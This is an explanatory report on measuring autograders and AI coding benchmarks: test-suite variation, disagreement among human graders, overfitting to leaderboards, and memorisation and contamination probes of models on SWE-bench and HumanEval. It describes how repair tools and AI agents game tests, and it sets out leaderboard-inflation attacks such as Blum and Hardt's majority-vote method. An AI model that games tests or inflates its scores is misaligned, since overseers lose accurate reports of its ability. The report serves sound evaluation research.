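| 42 and -42 | 50% |
| 42, -42 and 0 | 66.7% |
| 42, -42 and -10 | 33.3% |
| 42, -42 and 0, without checking the results | 100% |

The program is the same in every row. The last suite runs every line but never checks the return value, so almost any program would pass. The fourth and fifth suites both look sensible, but one gives twice the grade of the other because it happens to include an extra input that the program handles correctly.

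A coding benchmark that requires a program to pass every test would avoid some of this variation. The program here would fail all four suites that check the result for a negative number, but it would still pass the other two.

To see how large the effect is in general, Clegg and colleagues took nine Java classes and automatically created faulty versions, for example by deleting a statement or replacing a plus with a minus. For each class, they drew about 1,000 random suites of 10 to 100 tests from a pool of tests that people had written. The average faulty program scored about 96.5%, losing 3.5 points. A single program's grades varied between suites with a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, or 84% of the marks lost.

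The 84% is less alarming than it sounds, because a few points would rarely change a student's final result. The grades were high because each program contained only one small fault. Real student programs often contain several, and Clegg and colleagues think their grades could vary more. Grades also varied more with fewer tests. For one class, the standard deviation was about 9.5 points with 10 tests and 2.6 points with 100. Many courses use short test suites, although an instructor who chooses tests carefully should do better than a random draw.

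Of the properties Clegg and colleagues examined, coverage (the share of the program's lines that the tests run) typically influenced grades the most. Instructors can measure coverage before using a suite. Clegg and colleagues recommend aiming for 100%, though their last example shows why even full coverage is not enough.

Most autograders run tests that the instructor supplies. If such a tool agrees closely with human graders, much of that agreement may be due to the tests rather than the software. A different instructor could use the same software with weaker tests and get much worse results. To compare the software, researchers have to give every tool the same tests.

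Comparing autograding tools can take some work even when the tests are public. *A Survey on Grading Format of Automated Grading Tools for Programming Assignments* (Agrawal and Reed, 2022) examines the test formats that 12 tools accept. Most accept an established format, such as that of JUnit, a Java testing tool, but several have their own. In CodeLab, an instructor writes each test as an input and an expected output with an arrow between them, while Kattis reads inputs and outputs from separate files. Someone would have to translate the tests before running these tools on the same assignment.

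### Different graders give different grades

Human grades can be as unreliable as the tests. Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, asked 28 students with Java experience to grade first-year projects at King's College London. The students worked in seven groups of four, and everyone in a group graded the same 40 programs with the same marking guide.

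The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree completely and 0 or lower when they agree no more than by chance. A common rule is to draw no conclusions, even tentative ones, from grades with an alpha below 0.667. The average alpha was 0.2 for correctness and below 0.1 for the code's elegance, readability and documentation.

Individual graders were not very consistent either. Each received one program twice, in separate batches, and 22 did not notice. Only one of those 22 gave the program the same four grades both times.

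The graders were probably less consistent than an experienced teaching team, since most had never graded before. The projects were also open-ended, which left more room for disagreement than a short exercise with one right answer. And most programs received high grades, which can make alpha too low. When nearly everyone gets an A or a B, graders will often agree by chance, and alpha discounts that agreement.

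Still, the result makes it harder to judge a tool by its agreement with people. A tool that gives the same grade as a human grader 70% of the time is doing about as well as a second person if two people would also agree 70% of the time, but it is poor if they would agree 95% of the time. Researchers can measure how often human graders agree by having several people grade each program, but outsiders can do this only with access to the programs.

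### Four graders on the same answers

A study of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, shows that autograding methods can be compared when researchers test them on the same data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Dynamic and Static Analysis for Automated Grading SQL Statements*, collected 12,899 answers to 15 exercises in a database course at the Australian National University. Three teaching assistants graded a sample by hand, and the researchers averaged their marks. They then ran four automated methods on the same 255 graded pairs of statements.

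Three of the methods are simple and have obvious weaknesses. The first runs the student's query and gives full marks if the result matches that of the reference solution, and zero if it doesn't. It gives no credit to a student who included one column too many, and may give full marks to a badly wrong query if it and the reference solution both happen to return nothing. The second method compares the structure of the two queries, and the third compares their text. Both penalise a correct answer that looks different from the reference solution.

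Wang and colleagues' own method combines the three:

1. It runs every student's query. Those that return the right result get full marks and join the reference solution in a pool of correct answers.
2. If a query runs but returns the wrong result, the method compares its structure with every answer in the pool. The grade depends on the closest match.
3. If a query doesn't run at all, the method does the same with its text.

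Messer and colleagues' review gives the average error of each method against the human grades.

| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Combined | 8.37 |
| Running the query | 21.66 |
| Comparing structure | 26.01 |
| Comparing text | 29.89 |

The combined method's error is less than half that of any other. Every method graded the same answers, so neither the mix of good and bad answers nor the strictness of the teaching assistants can explain the difference. If the four figures had come from four separate courses, comparing them would reveal very little about the methods. For instance, running the queries would have produced almost no error in a course where every query was either perfect or worthless.

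The comparison is not entirely fair, though. The developers ran all four methods themselves, and their own could compare a faulty query with every correct answer students had submitted, while the structure and text methods had only one reference solution for each exercise. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger pool of correct answers rather than from combining methods. Someone with the data could test this by giving the structure method the same pool. Wang and colleagues describe their dataset as ready for public release, so they evidently intended to allow such checks.

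### Why researchers keep student data private

Researchers have good reasons not to publish students' work, so the 84% in Messer and colleagues' review is not a measure of carelessness.

Privacy is the most serious reason for withholding data. A program may contain a student's name in a comment, and a grade is personal information even if the program is not. Kiesler and colleagues point out that researchers seldom plan to publish data when they start a study, so they do not ask students for permission or include publication in their application to an ethics board. Getting permission afterwards is difficult because the students may have left. Removing identifying details takes time and can remove information that other researchers need.

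The King's College team met several of these problems when they published the programs from their grading experiment. Their university had approved the release of the code, which research assistants checked was anonymous, but not the release of the students' original grades, so the public grades all come from the experiment. The team also had to leave out the reports that students had submitted with their programs, because they could not anonymise the reports adequately.

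Instructors also want to reuse their assignments, since writing new ones takes a lot of work. King's College set the same project every year from 2017 to 2021 with only minor changes. If the instructors had published the first year's programs straight away, every later class could have copied from them.

The remaining reasons have more to do with incentives. Kiesler and colleagues report that preparing data for publication takes at least as much effort as writing the paper and brings little recognition. Journals and conferences rarely ask to see the data. When they do, reviewers may not know what to look for because they have no guidelines. Kiesler, Schiffner and Schulz (2025) noted this lack of guidelines when they organised a conference session on the problem, *How Do I Review This?* Some researchers offer to send data on request instead, but this only works if they reply and still have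 the files.

None of these reasons applies equally to every part of a dataset. Privacy is a reason to withhold students' programs and grades, but not the tests or the assignment. Instructors who want to reuse an assignment have a reason to withhold it, its tests and any solutions, but only until the course stops using it. Researchers who cannot release everything can often release some parts, but comparing autograders usually requires all of them.

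Asking students early also helps. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that about 94% of students in a bioinformatics course agreed to let an AI model grade their written answers. The share might be lower if researchers also asked for permission to publish the answers.

### What is already public

Despite these obstacles, there is a fair amount of public data. Kiesler and colleagues searched for datasets in late 2023. Their catalogue, on the website of the computing-education project SPLICE, has almost 50 entries. Many would be little use for testing an autograder because they contain things like survey responses or students' keystroke records. Kiesler and colleagues also warn that some datasets lack precise task descriptions, test cases or model solutions.

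FalconCode, one of the largest datasets of student code, contains over 1.5 million Python programs by more than 2,000 students and includes unit tests. Human grades are much harder to find. According to the King's College researchers, public datasets that contain grades often record only whether each program passed a set of automated tests. A developer who tested an autograder against those grades would be measuring how well it agrees with another autograder.

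The King's College dataset, Menagerie, was meant to fill this gap. It contains 667 Java programs, along with the assignment, starter code and marking guide. It also includes grades and written feedback for 272 submissions. Since several people graded each of these, a developer can compare how much a tool disagrees with the graders to how much the graders disagree with each other.

Menagerie doesn't suit the most common kind of autograder, which runs unit tests. Students had to build a simulation of predators and prey, but they chose the species and designed much of the program themselves. An instructor can't easily write unit tests for functions whose names and behaviour each student decides. Menagerie is better suited to tools that assess code quality, or to AI models that read a program and grade it as a person would.

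The classroom experiment with AI hints and failing tests now also has a public dataset, but studies of AI grading still use different material. *StepGrade* (2025) tests an AI grader on 30 Python assignments and reports closer agreement with human grades than ordinary prompting. The bioinformatics study compares several AI models on written answers from its own course. Its results can show which model did best on those answers, but the two studies can't be used to decide whether one's grader is better than the other's.

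A better example of reuse comes from research on repairing student programs, a task closely related to giving feedback. In *Benchmarking Educational Program Repair*, Koutcheme, Dainese and colleagues (2024) combined part of FalconCode with a public dataset from the National University of Singapore. They trained five small AI models on earlier FalconCode programs and asked them to fix faulty ones. A repair counted as successful if the new program passed all the unit tests. The table shows how often the three largest models succeeded with a single attempt.

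| Model | FalconCode, easy | FalconCode, hard | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, 1 billion parameters | 16.9% | 26.4% | 7.4% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion parameters | 16.1% | 13.9% | 11.2% |
| StarCoder, 3 billion parameters | 19.1% | 14.6% | 12.3% |

The smallest of the three models was clearly the best on the hard FalconCode assignments and clearly the worst on the Singapore ones. If one team had published the smaller StarCoder model's 26.4% and another the larger model's 12.3%, each from a private dataset, readers would have concluded that the smaller model was twice as good, even though the larger one was well ahead on the Singapore programs.

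Koutcheme and colleagues suspect that the smaller models overfitted to the hard FalconCode assignments, which were more common in the training data. They suspect this because some models did better on the hard assignments than on the easy ones, and this advantage did not carry over to the Singapore programs. They recommend that researchers report results on both a common benchmark and their own private data. The benchmark allows comparison with other tools, and the private data help check whether a tool does well only on programs that its developers have already seen or that were in an AI model's public training data.

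## Overfitting: fitting a test without having seen it

Koutcheme and colleagues could check their suspicion of overfitting because they had a second set of programs, from Singapore. Overfitting means doing well on particular tests through choices fitted to them, without doing equally well on new tests of the same kind. It differs from memorisation, which is a model's ability to reproduce specific content from its training data. A model can memorise a benchmark's solutions only if they were in that data, but a developer can overfit using only its scores, by trying many versions of a system and keeping the one that scores highest. This fits the system to the benchmark even if neither the developer nor the system ever saw a test.

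### The best of 100 equal variants

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, which its makers drew at random from a large pool, and a system would solve 50% of the whole pool. Its score on the 500 tasks will usually be a little above or below 50%. If each task is like a coin toss, the standard error (the typical size of this deviation) is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.0224, or about 2.2 percentage points.

Now suppose the developer builds 100 variants of the system with different prompts and settings, each of which would solve 50% of the pool. Their benchmark scores still differ by luck, and the developer publishes the highest. If the variants are independent, the highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.51 standard errors above the true value, so the published score will be about 5.6 points too high. On 500 new tasks, that variant would score about 50%.

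The same calculation for other numbers of tasks and variants gives the following average errors, in percentage points.

| Tasks | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 (as in HumanEval) | 6.0 | 9.8 | 12.7 |
| 500 (as in SWE-bench Verified) | 3.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The size of the benchmark matters more than the number of variants. 1,000 attempts on 10,000 tasks inflate the score less than ten attempts on 500. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping a test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, because if the test set is used to choose a system, its score there will overstate its performance, sometimes substantially.

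In practice, some variants are better than others, and the one with the highest score is often a good choice, but its score is still likely to be too high.

Real variants are also rarely independent. Two independent systems that each solve half of the 500 tasks would disagree on about 250, meaning that one solves the task and the other doesn't. Two variants of the same model might disagree on only 25. Their scores then have a correlation of 0.9, and the expected error for the best of 100 such variants shrinks to √(1 − 0.9) × 5.6, or about 1.8 points. If the 500 tasks happen to suit the underlying model, all 100 variants benefit, so the developer can exploit luck only on the few tasks where they differ. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) takes its title from this effect.

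### How much a result reveals

So far the developer has built all the variants before looking at the scores. More often, a developer looks at a score, changes something and tries again, so each new version depends on what the developer has learned about the tests from earlier scores.

We can use bits to measure the most a result could reveal. One bit distinguishes two possible outcomes, two bits distinguish four, and *k* bits distinguish 2^*k*. The limits for a suite of 20 hidden tests are as follows.

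| Feedback on each submission | Possible outcomes | Information, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 bits |
| Whether the program passed every test | 2 | 1 bit |
| Number of tests passed | 21 | log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits |
| Result of each named test | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 20 bits |

A result usually reveals less than the maximum. For example, if almost every submission passes 18 or more tests, the count is fairly predictable and reveals much less than 4.4 bits. The total information revealed also depends on how often the solver can submit, which rationing schemes like Waterloo's release tokens limit.

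Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that giving a developer only a few bits of feedback on a test limits overfitting. A developer who has received *k* bits has seen one of at most 2^*k* possible sequences of results. If we know how the developer would respond to each sequence, there are at most 2^*k* possible final systems. The chance that the final system's score is badly wrong is therefore at most 2^*k* times the chance for a system fixed in advance.

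With 500 tasks, a standard bound puts the chance that a fixed system scores at least 10 points too high at no more than 1 in 22,000. After the developer gets ten yes-or-no answers from the test, the limit rises to about 5%. A full score has 501 possible values, or almost nine bits, so after two full scores the bound guarantees nothing. The bound has to cover even a developer who uses every bit to cheat, so this result doesn't show that looking at two scores usually causes serious overfitting.

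Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how someone could cheat using only total scores. Their example is a prediction competition in which every answer is yes or no:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random lists, the lists that survive the second step are only about 50.6% right on average. A majority vote among them combines these small advantages and should score about 61%. The attacker has learned nothing about the subject and would still get 50% on new questions. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the attack inflated the score on the 4,000 answers behind the leaderboard, while its answers to another 8,000 questions remained random guesses.

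This attack would not work on a coding benchmark, because random programs fail almost everything. Results for individual tasks would be easier to abuse. If two independent variants each solve half the tasks, a developer could assign each task to a variant that solved it before and score about 75% without improving either. Anyone can get per-task results for SWE-bench by running the grader themselves. Few developers would be so blatant, but someone who keeps adjusting a prompt until certain failed tasks pass is doing something similar on a smaller scale.

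### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Instead of banning repeated use of a test set, an organiser can reveal less each time. Dwork and colleagues call their method the reusable holdout. It requires two datasets of the same kind: training data, which the analyst can use freely, and held-out data, which only an algorithm can see. The main version works like this:

1. The analyst submits a system for checking.
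2. The algorithm compares its accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, the algorithm returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that this figure holds up.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out accuracy with some random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

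The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. An analyst who doesn't overfit can ask a very large number of questions, because only the answers in step 4 use up the budget.

To test the method, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin toss, so no system could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. The simulated analyst picked 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both datasets and combined them. The resulting system scored over 63% on the same held-out data when measured in the ordinary way. With the reusable holdout, the analyst did not overfit, although the reported accuracy could be off by up to four points. When 20 of the features were informative, the analyst still found a good system.

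Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that the number of times an analyst can safely use the held-out data grows roughly with the square of its size. This favours large datasets over benchmarks with a few hundred tasks. A coding benchmark would also need a second set of similar tasks as training data.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and needs only the test set. They designed it for leaderboards, where it isn't necessary to report every score accurately as long as the best one is right. The organiser chooses a step size, and the Ladder applies this rule to each submission:

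1. Calculate the submission's score, but do not show it.
2. If it beats the best score shown so far by more than one step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and show it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

With a step of two points on a 500-task benchmark, a series of submissions might go as follows.

| Submission | Actual score | Score needed | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
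| 1 | 50.4% | Any | 50% |
| 2 | 51.4% | More than 52% | 50% |
| 3 | 52.6% | More than 52% | 52% |
| 4 | 53.8% | More than 54% | 52% |
| 5 | 54.6% | More than 54% | 54% |

The developer never finds out that the second and fourth submissions scored slightly better than the ones before. Those small gains could easily be luck, and a developer who built on them might be fitting the noise. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error an attacker can cause grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions can make it ten times as large. The Ladder's maximum error grows far more slowly, with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions.

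A good step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt made a version that sets the step by comparing each new submission with the previous best, task by task. On 500 tasks, a submission whose results differ from the previous best on 25 would need a lead of about one percentage point, while one that differs on 250 would need about three.

The Ladder can run separately for each team, but then a team with several accounts can get more information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

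### Why Kaggle leaderboards held up

Overfitting ought to be common on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, because thousands of teams may enter the same competition, submit repeatedly, and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Kaggle decides the final ranking on a separate part of the test set, so anyone with both sets of scores can measure the overfitting.

Roelofs and colleagues did this in 2019 for about 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the public leaderboards predicted the private rankings remarkably well, a result that "deeply surprised" its authors. It also describes a study by Recht and colleagues, who collected new data for the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet and found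 that models kept nearly the same order. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise found that selecting a model's settings caused no overfitting in about 60% of runs.

The arithmetic above partly explains this. Machine-learning test sets typically contain at least 10,000 examples, so even the best of 100 independent variants would score only about 1.3 points too high. Competing systems also tend to be similar. In a Kaggle competition on judging photo quality, Blum and Hardt found that the scores of the top 50 submissions were highly correlated, apparently because the systems failed on roughly the same photos. When they reran all 1,785 valid submissions through the Ladder, the ranking hardly changed.

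Blum and Hardt also suggest that people may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. Someone who checks only whether a new version is clearly better than the last gets very little information from each score.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a related explanation with AI agents that do machine-learning research. The agents, based on Anthropic's Claude, developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Some saw a full score after each attempt, while others learned only whether the new model beat the previous best. The agents with less feedback did at least as well, so honest agents gained little from the detail in the scores.

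In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues condensed agents' strategies into 32 tokens each (words or parts of words) and gave them to new agents that had the training data but not the validation data. The new agents largely matched the original results. The researchers conclude that good strategies tend to be short lists of familiar choices, which leave little room to fit the quirks of a particular test set.

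The same agents did overfit when they had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximise their score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, they did more than 10% better on the validation data than on the held-out data. These gains disappeared when new agents tried to reproduce them from a short description.

This suggests that selection alone often does little harm, at least when test sets are large and people aren't trying to exploit them. Coding benchmarks are much smaller. With yes-or-no feedback, 5,000 validation examples, 50 attempts and seven improvements, the final score is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to be within about 4.7 points of the true score. With 500 tasks, the same formula guarantees only a margin of about 15 points. The actual error would probably be much smaller, but a margin that wide can't distinguish most of the systems at the top of a leaderboard.

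### Repairing student programs

A single program often has fewer than ten tests, and overfitting is easy to find at that scale. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues studied GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, two tools that repair faulty programs automatically. Both try many small changes, mostly deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program, until every test passes. They use test results to guide the search and have no understanding of the task. Earlier studies had usually judged such repairs on the same tests the tool had used to find them.

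Smith and colleagues collected 998 faulty programs from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. Each of the six assignments had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the task description, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to run every branch of a reference solution. The researchers gave the repair tools the instructor's tests and held back the generated ones to check the repairs.

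For about 60% of the programs it tried, GenProg found a repair that passed all the tests it was given. TrpAutoRepair did so for 57%. But the median repair from either tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break something than to fix something. Repairs were also worse when the tools had fewer tests to work with.

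One assignment asked for the median of three numbers, and one student's program failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. The researchers gave GenProg the generated tests and held back the instructor's. GenProg added a rule that often returns the third number when the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six generated tests, (2, 0, 1), had a second number smaller than the first, and its median is the third number, so the repaired program passed all six. It also passed the instructor's test (8, 2, 6), which the original had failed, but it now returned 8 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2), when the answer to both is 6. The repair therefore reduced the number of instructor tests the program passed from six of seven to five.

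The students faced a similar problem to the tools. They could submit as often as they liked, but saw only how many tests had run and how many had passed. With seven tests, each submission gave them at most three bits of information. Like the tools' programs, their final programs often passed the instructor's tests but failed some of the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the tools.

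Smith and colleagues call this overfitting in both cases, but the word may be misleading for students. A student can read the task, try in good faith to solve it, and make a mistake that the instructor's tests miss, as with the duplicates bug in the `median` example. That program would pass the instructor's tests and fail the other suite even if the student had never seen a test result. GenProg's repair, by contrast, was clearly selected for passing the tests, because the tool had nothing else to guide it.

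Le, Thung and colleagues later also found overfitting in repair tools that analyse what a program means instead of trying random changes. In 2026, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues) applied the two-suite design to AI coding agents. The agents can see tests of individual features, but not the held-out tests, which combine those features in the way a real user might.

AI systems can also rely too much on the examples in a problem description. Silva and Perera (2026), in *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, note that some systems accept a program as soon as it passes the public tests, which are often too easy to reveal its faults. When they removed the examples from 80 recent problems, pass rates rose for two models that wrote their code in one attempt, from 40.8% to 46.3% for GPT-5 mini and from 60.4% to 62.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. With only 80 problems, the increases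 may be luck, but there is no sign that these models needed the examples.

### When a familiar task changes

A direct way to test today's models for overfitting is to change a benchmark slightly and see whether their scores drop. In October 2026, Lo and Lo released MaxxBench, which does this with 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original software tasks, according to Epoch AI. They changed each task's requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match.

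Researchers at Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR repeated the comparison in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) by running two models on both versions of the 89 tasks.

| Pass rate | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 83.8% | 75.8% |
| Modified tasks | 68.0% | 62.5% |
| Drop in points | 15.8 | 13.3 |

They ran each original task four times and each modified task twice. The standard error of each drop would be only six or seven points even if repeated runs of a task always gave the same result and the two versions of a task were unrelated. The versions have a lot in common, so the real standard error is probably lower, and chance is unlikely to explain the drops.

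The researchers think the models may have overfitted to the benchmark. They distinguish "benchmaxxing", in which a developer optimises for a benchmark without using its test items, from "benchleaking", in which the items enter the training data. Either could explain the drop in scores.

Picking the best variant would probably not be enough to cause the observed drops. If the scores on the modified tasks are the true ones, the best of 100 independent variants would score 12 or 13 points too high on 89 tasks, which is close to those drops. But if the variants disagreed on only 5% of tasks, the best would score about four points too high. A developer could fit the benchmark much more closely by training on thousands of similar tasks, but we can't tell from the scores whether anyone did.

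Memorisation is also possible. DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch, which makes it less likely that models had already seen the solutions but doesn't rule it out. The replication also found signs that Kimi-K3.1-Pro recalls hidden rules from a different benchmark. The models' wrong answers might be better evidence of memorisation than their scores. If a model often does exactly what the original task required when the new instructions say otherwise, it may be remembering the original, or it may just be following a habit. Many projects have a file called README, so a model that uses that name when asked for lowercase names has not necessarily seen the task before.

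The simplest alternative is that the modified tasks are harder. An extra requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong, and an unusual one is easy to overlook. Both models worked on the same modified tasks, so their similar drops do not help rule this out. Kimi-K3.1-Pro also stayed ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by 5.5 points instead of 8, as we might expect if the changes made the tasks harder for all models.

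Running a model from before DeepSWE's release on both versions would help, because nobody could have fitted that model to the benchmark. If it lost about as many points, the likely explanation would be added difficulty, although an older, weaker model might handle the changes less well for other reasons. A better experiment would start before a benchmark is published. Its developers could write two versions of every task, choose at random which one to publish, and keep the other private. Neither set would be systematically harder, so if later models did much better on the published versions, the cause would have to be fitting or memorisation.

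## Memorisation: when tasks, solutions and tests enter the training data

The models may have scored lower on the modified DeepSWE tasks because they had memorised the originals, but there are other explanations. To find out what a model has memorised, researchers have to look at what it writes as well as how often it passes. They have found, for example, a model that can write out nearly all of HumanEval with its solutions. Measuring how much memorisation raises a score is much harder.

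### What may be in the training data

Three parts of a coding task can end up in training data, and each helps a model in a different way. In the `median` example, they would help as follows.

| In the training data | What the model could gain |
|---|---|
| Task description | It has met the problem before, but still has to write the function |
| Reference solution | It could write the function from memory |
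| Hidden tests | It could hard-code the answers, or learn that an empty list must return `None` although the task never said so |

SWE-bench's tasks, solutions and tests are all public. A model may also know a repository well without having seen the pull request that contains the solution. There are many public copies of Django's code, and a model that remembers where Django checks usernames will find some bugs faster, as would a programmer who has used Django for years. This knowledge helps with the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the model has seen the answer.

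Sometimes a model doesn't need to have memorised the solution, because the issue contains it. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) cites a manual check in which Aleithan and colleagues found the solution in the issue text or comments for 32.67% of the successful patches they examined.

### How much a score can rise

Exposure means that part of a task was in the training data. Inflation means that the score is higher than it would have been without the exposure. Exposure does not always cause inflation, because a model can see a solution once and retain nothing useful, or remember the solution to a task it would have solved anyway.

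A simple model connects the two. Let *c* be the share of tasks the model has learned, *p* its pass rate on the other tasks, and *q* its pass rate on the learned ones. Then

observed score = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cq*

If the model has memorised a fraction *c* = 0.20 of the tasks, and passes *q* = 95% of those and *p* = 60% of the rest, its score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. Without memorisation it would have scored 0.60, so the inflation is *c*(*q* − *p*), or 7 percentage points.

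| Learned (*c*) | Pass rate on the rest (*p*) | Pass rate on learned tasks (*q*) | Score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 95% | 67% | 7 points |
| 20% | 90% | 95% | 91% | 1 point |
| 20% | 5% | 95% | 23% | 18 points |
| 50% | 39% | 95% | 67% | 28 points |

Two of these models score 67%, but memorisation added four times as many points to one score as to the other. Weak models gain the most, because they would have failed most of the tasks they memorised. Inflation can also change a ranking. A clean model that scores 65% would appear two points behind the model in the top row, but without the inflation it would be five points ahead.

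The formula assumes that the learned tasks are no easier than the rest. This may be wrong, since people probably copy and discuss short, simple problems more often. If the model in the top row would have passed 80% of the learned tasks anyway, the inflation is only 3 points, although *c*, *p*, *q* and the score are unchanged. *The benchmark leak* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, reports that one model passed leaked problems from the APPS coding benchmark 4.9 times as often as the other problems. Here too, we can't say how much of the gap is due to the leak without knowing how hard the two groups were.

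### Asking a model to recite the answer

The most direct way to detect exposure is to get a model to reproduce a task or its solution. OpenAI did this in February 2026 for SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests.
2. It questioned the other model over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. It could also write the opening words of the other model's answer.
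3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, from "none" to "strong".
4. When the rating was strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

OpenAI published one strong example for each model, after checking them by hand. They are not equally convincing.

The best example of memorisation comes from Gemini. Given only the ID of a Django task, it described a bug that let usernames end with a line break, named the right file and wrote the corrected pattern for valid usernames. The ID consists of the project's name and a number, so Gemini could not have derived these details from it.

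GPT-5.2 received more help. The task was to stop Django's login function from querying the database when there is no username, and GPT-5's hint included most of the issue's title. GPT-5.2 produced the two lines that the real fix had added, including a check for a missing password, which the hint did not mention. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before the code that looks for a username under another name, such as an email address, so the function would reject some valid logins. The real fix puts them after that code.

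Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, almost word for word, a comment and several lines of code that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had deleted. Copies of Astropy from before the fix all contain those lines. The prompt also included a description of what the fix was meant to stop. The quotation is good evidence that the model had learned Astropy's old code, but much weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

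OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recite, so we can't use its results to estimate *c*. It found evidence that models are more likely to succeed on tasks they have seen, because they know details that the issue leaves out, such as the name of a new Django parameter. But it gave no separate pass rates for tasks with and without signs of recall. When OpenAI probed the models on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, contamination was much rarer, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

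The method also cannot rule out contamination. A model that recites a long and unusual passage was almost certainly trained on it, but failure to recite a passage may only mean that the model declined to answer or needs a different prompt.

### Solving the same task five times

Song tested Claude Opus 4.6 for memorisation without asking it to recite anything, by giving it the issue text for nine SWE-bench Verified tasks and having it solve each one in five separate sessions. The idea is that a model working from memory will write the same patch every time, while one that works the problem out will write different patches.

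Three of the nine were the tasks from OpenAI's examples. Song ran the tests in separate sessions with a copy of the repository. The table shows those three tasks and one other.

| Task | Five patches | Average time | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django, missing username | Identical, same as the gold patch | 4.5 seconds | 5 of 5 |
| Django, line break in username | Identical, close to the gold patch | 5.5 seconds | 5 of 5 |
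| Astropy, deleted lines | All different | 16.8 seconds | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy, a second task | Almost identical, unlike the gold patch | 7.3 seconds | 0 of 5 |

On both Django tasks, the model wrote the patch immediately, without any analysis. Song takes this as evidence of memorisation, and it may well be. But each fix changes or adds only two lines, which leaves little room for variety. The description of the username issue that Gemini recited also includes the corrected pattern. If the real issue does too, a model could copy the pattern and produce five identical patches without having memorised the fix.

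On the Astropy task that Opus 4.5 had partly recited, Opus 4.6 wrote five different patches, all of which failed. Song concludes that the task was wrongly labelled as contaminated for this model. This shows that a model from the same family can fail to benefit from a task that looked contaminated, though Opus 4.6 may still have seen the task. The study is too small to show how well the method works in general.

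### Base models that continue the test set

A base model is a language model trained to continue text but not yet trained as an assistant. Researchers usually test one by giving it a few solved examples and a new question, then cutting off its output after the answer. For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR let four base models keep writing after the answer.

After solving one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, with their reference solutions, although none of these was in its input. It also reproduced the original's misspelling "examble".

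The researchers compared everything the models wrote with the 20 benchmarks they used. They ignored differences in capital letters and spacing but otherwise required an exact match with both the question and the reference answer, so an equivalent program with different variable names did not count.

| Base model | Task text reproduced | Text and solution reproduced | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
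| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 98.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 78.0% | 73.8% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.0% | 9.1% | 76.4% |
| Hy3-preview | 18.9% | 6.7% | 88.7% |

DeepSeek's model reproduced more than twice as many descriptions as solutions, so counting descriptions alone would have overstated how many answers it could recite. The gap was larger for ERNIE on HumanEval+, which uses HumanEval's problems with more tests and can have different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of the problems, but it reproduced both the text and the HumanEval+ solution for only 6.1%.

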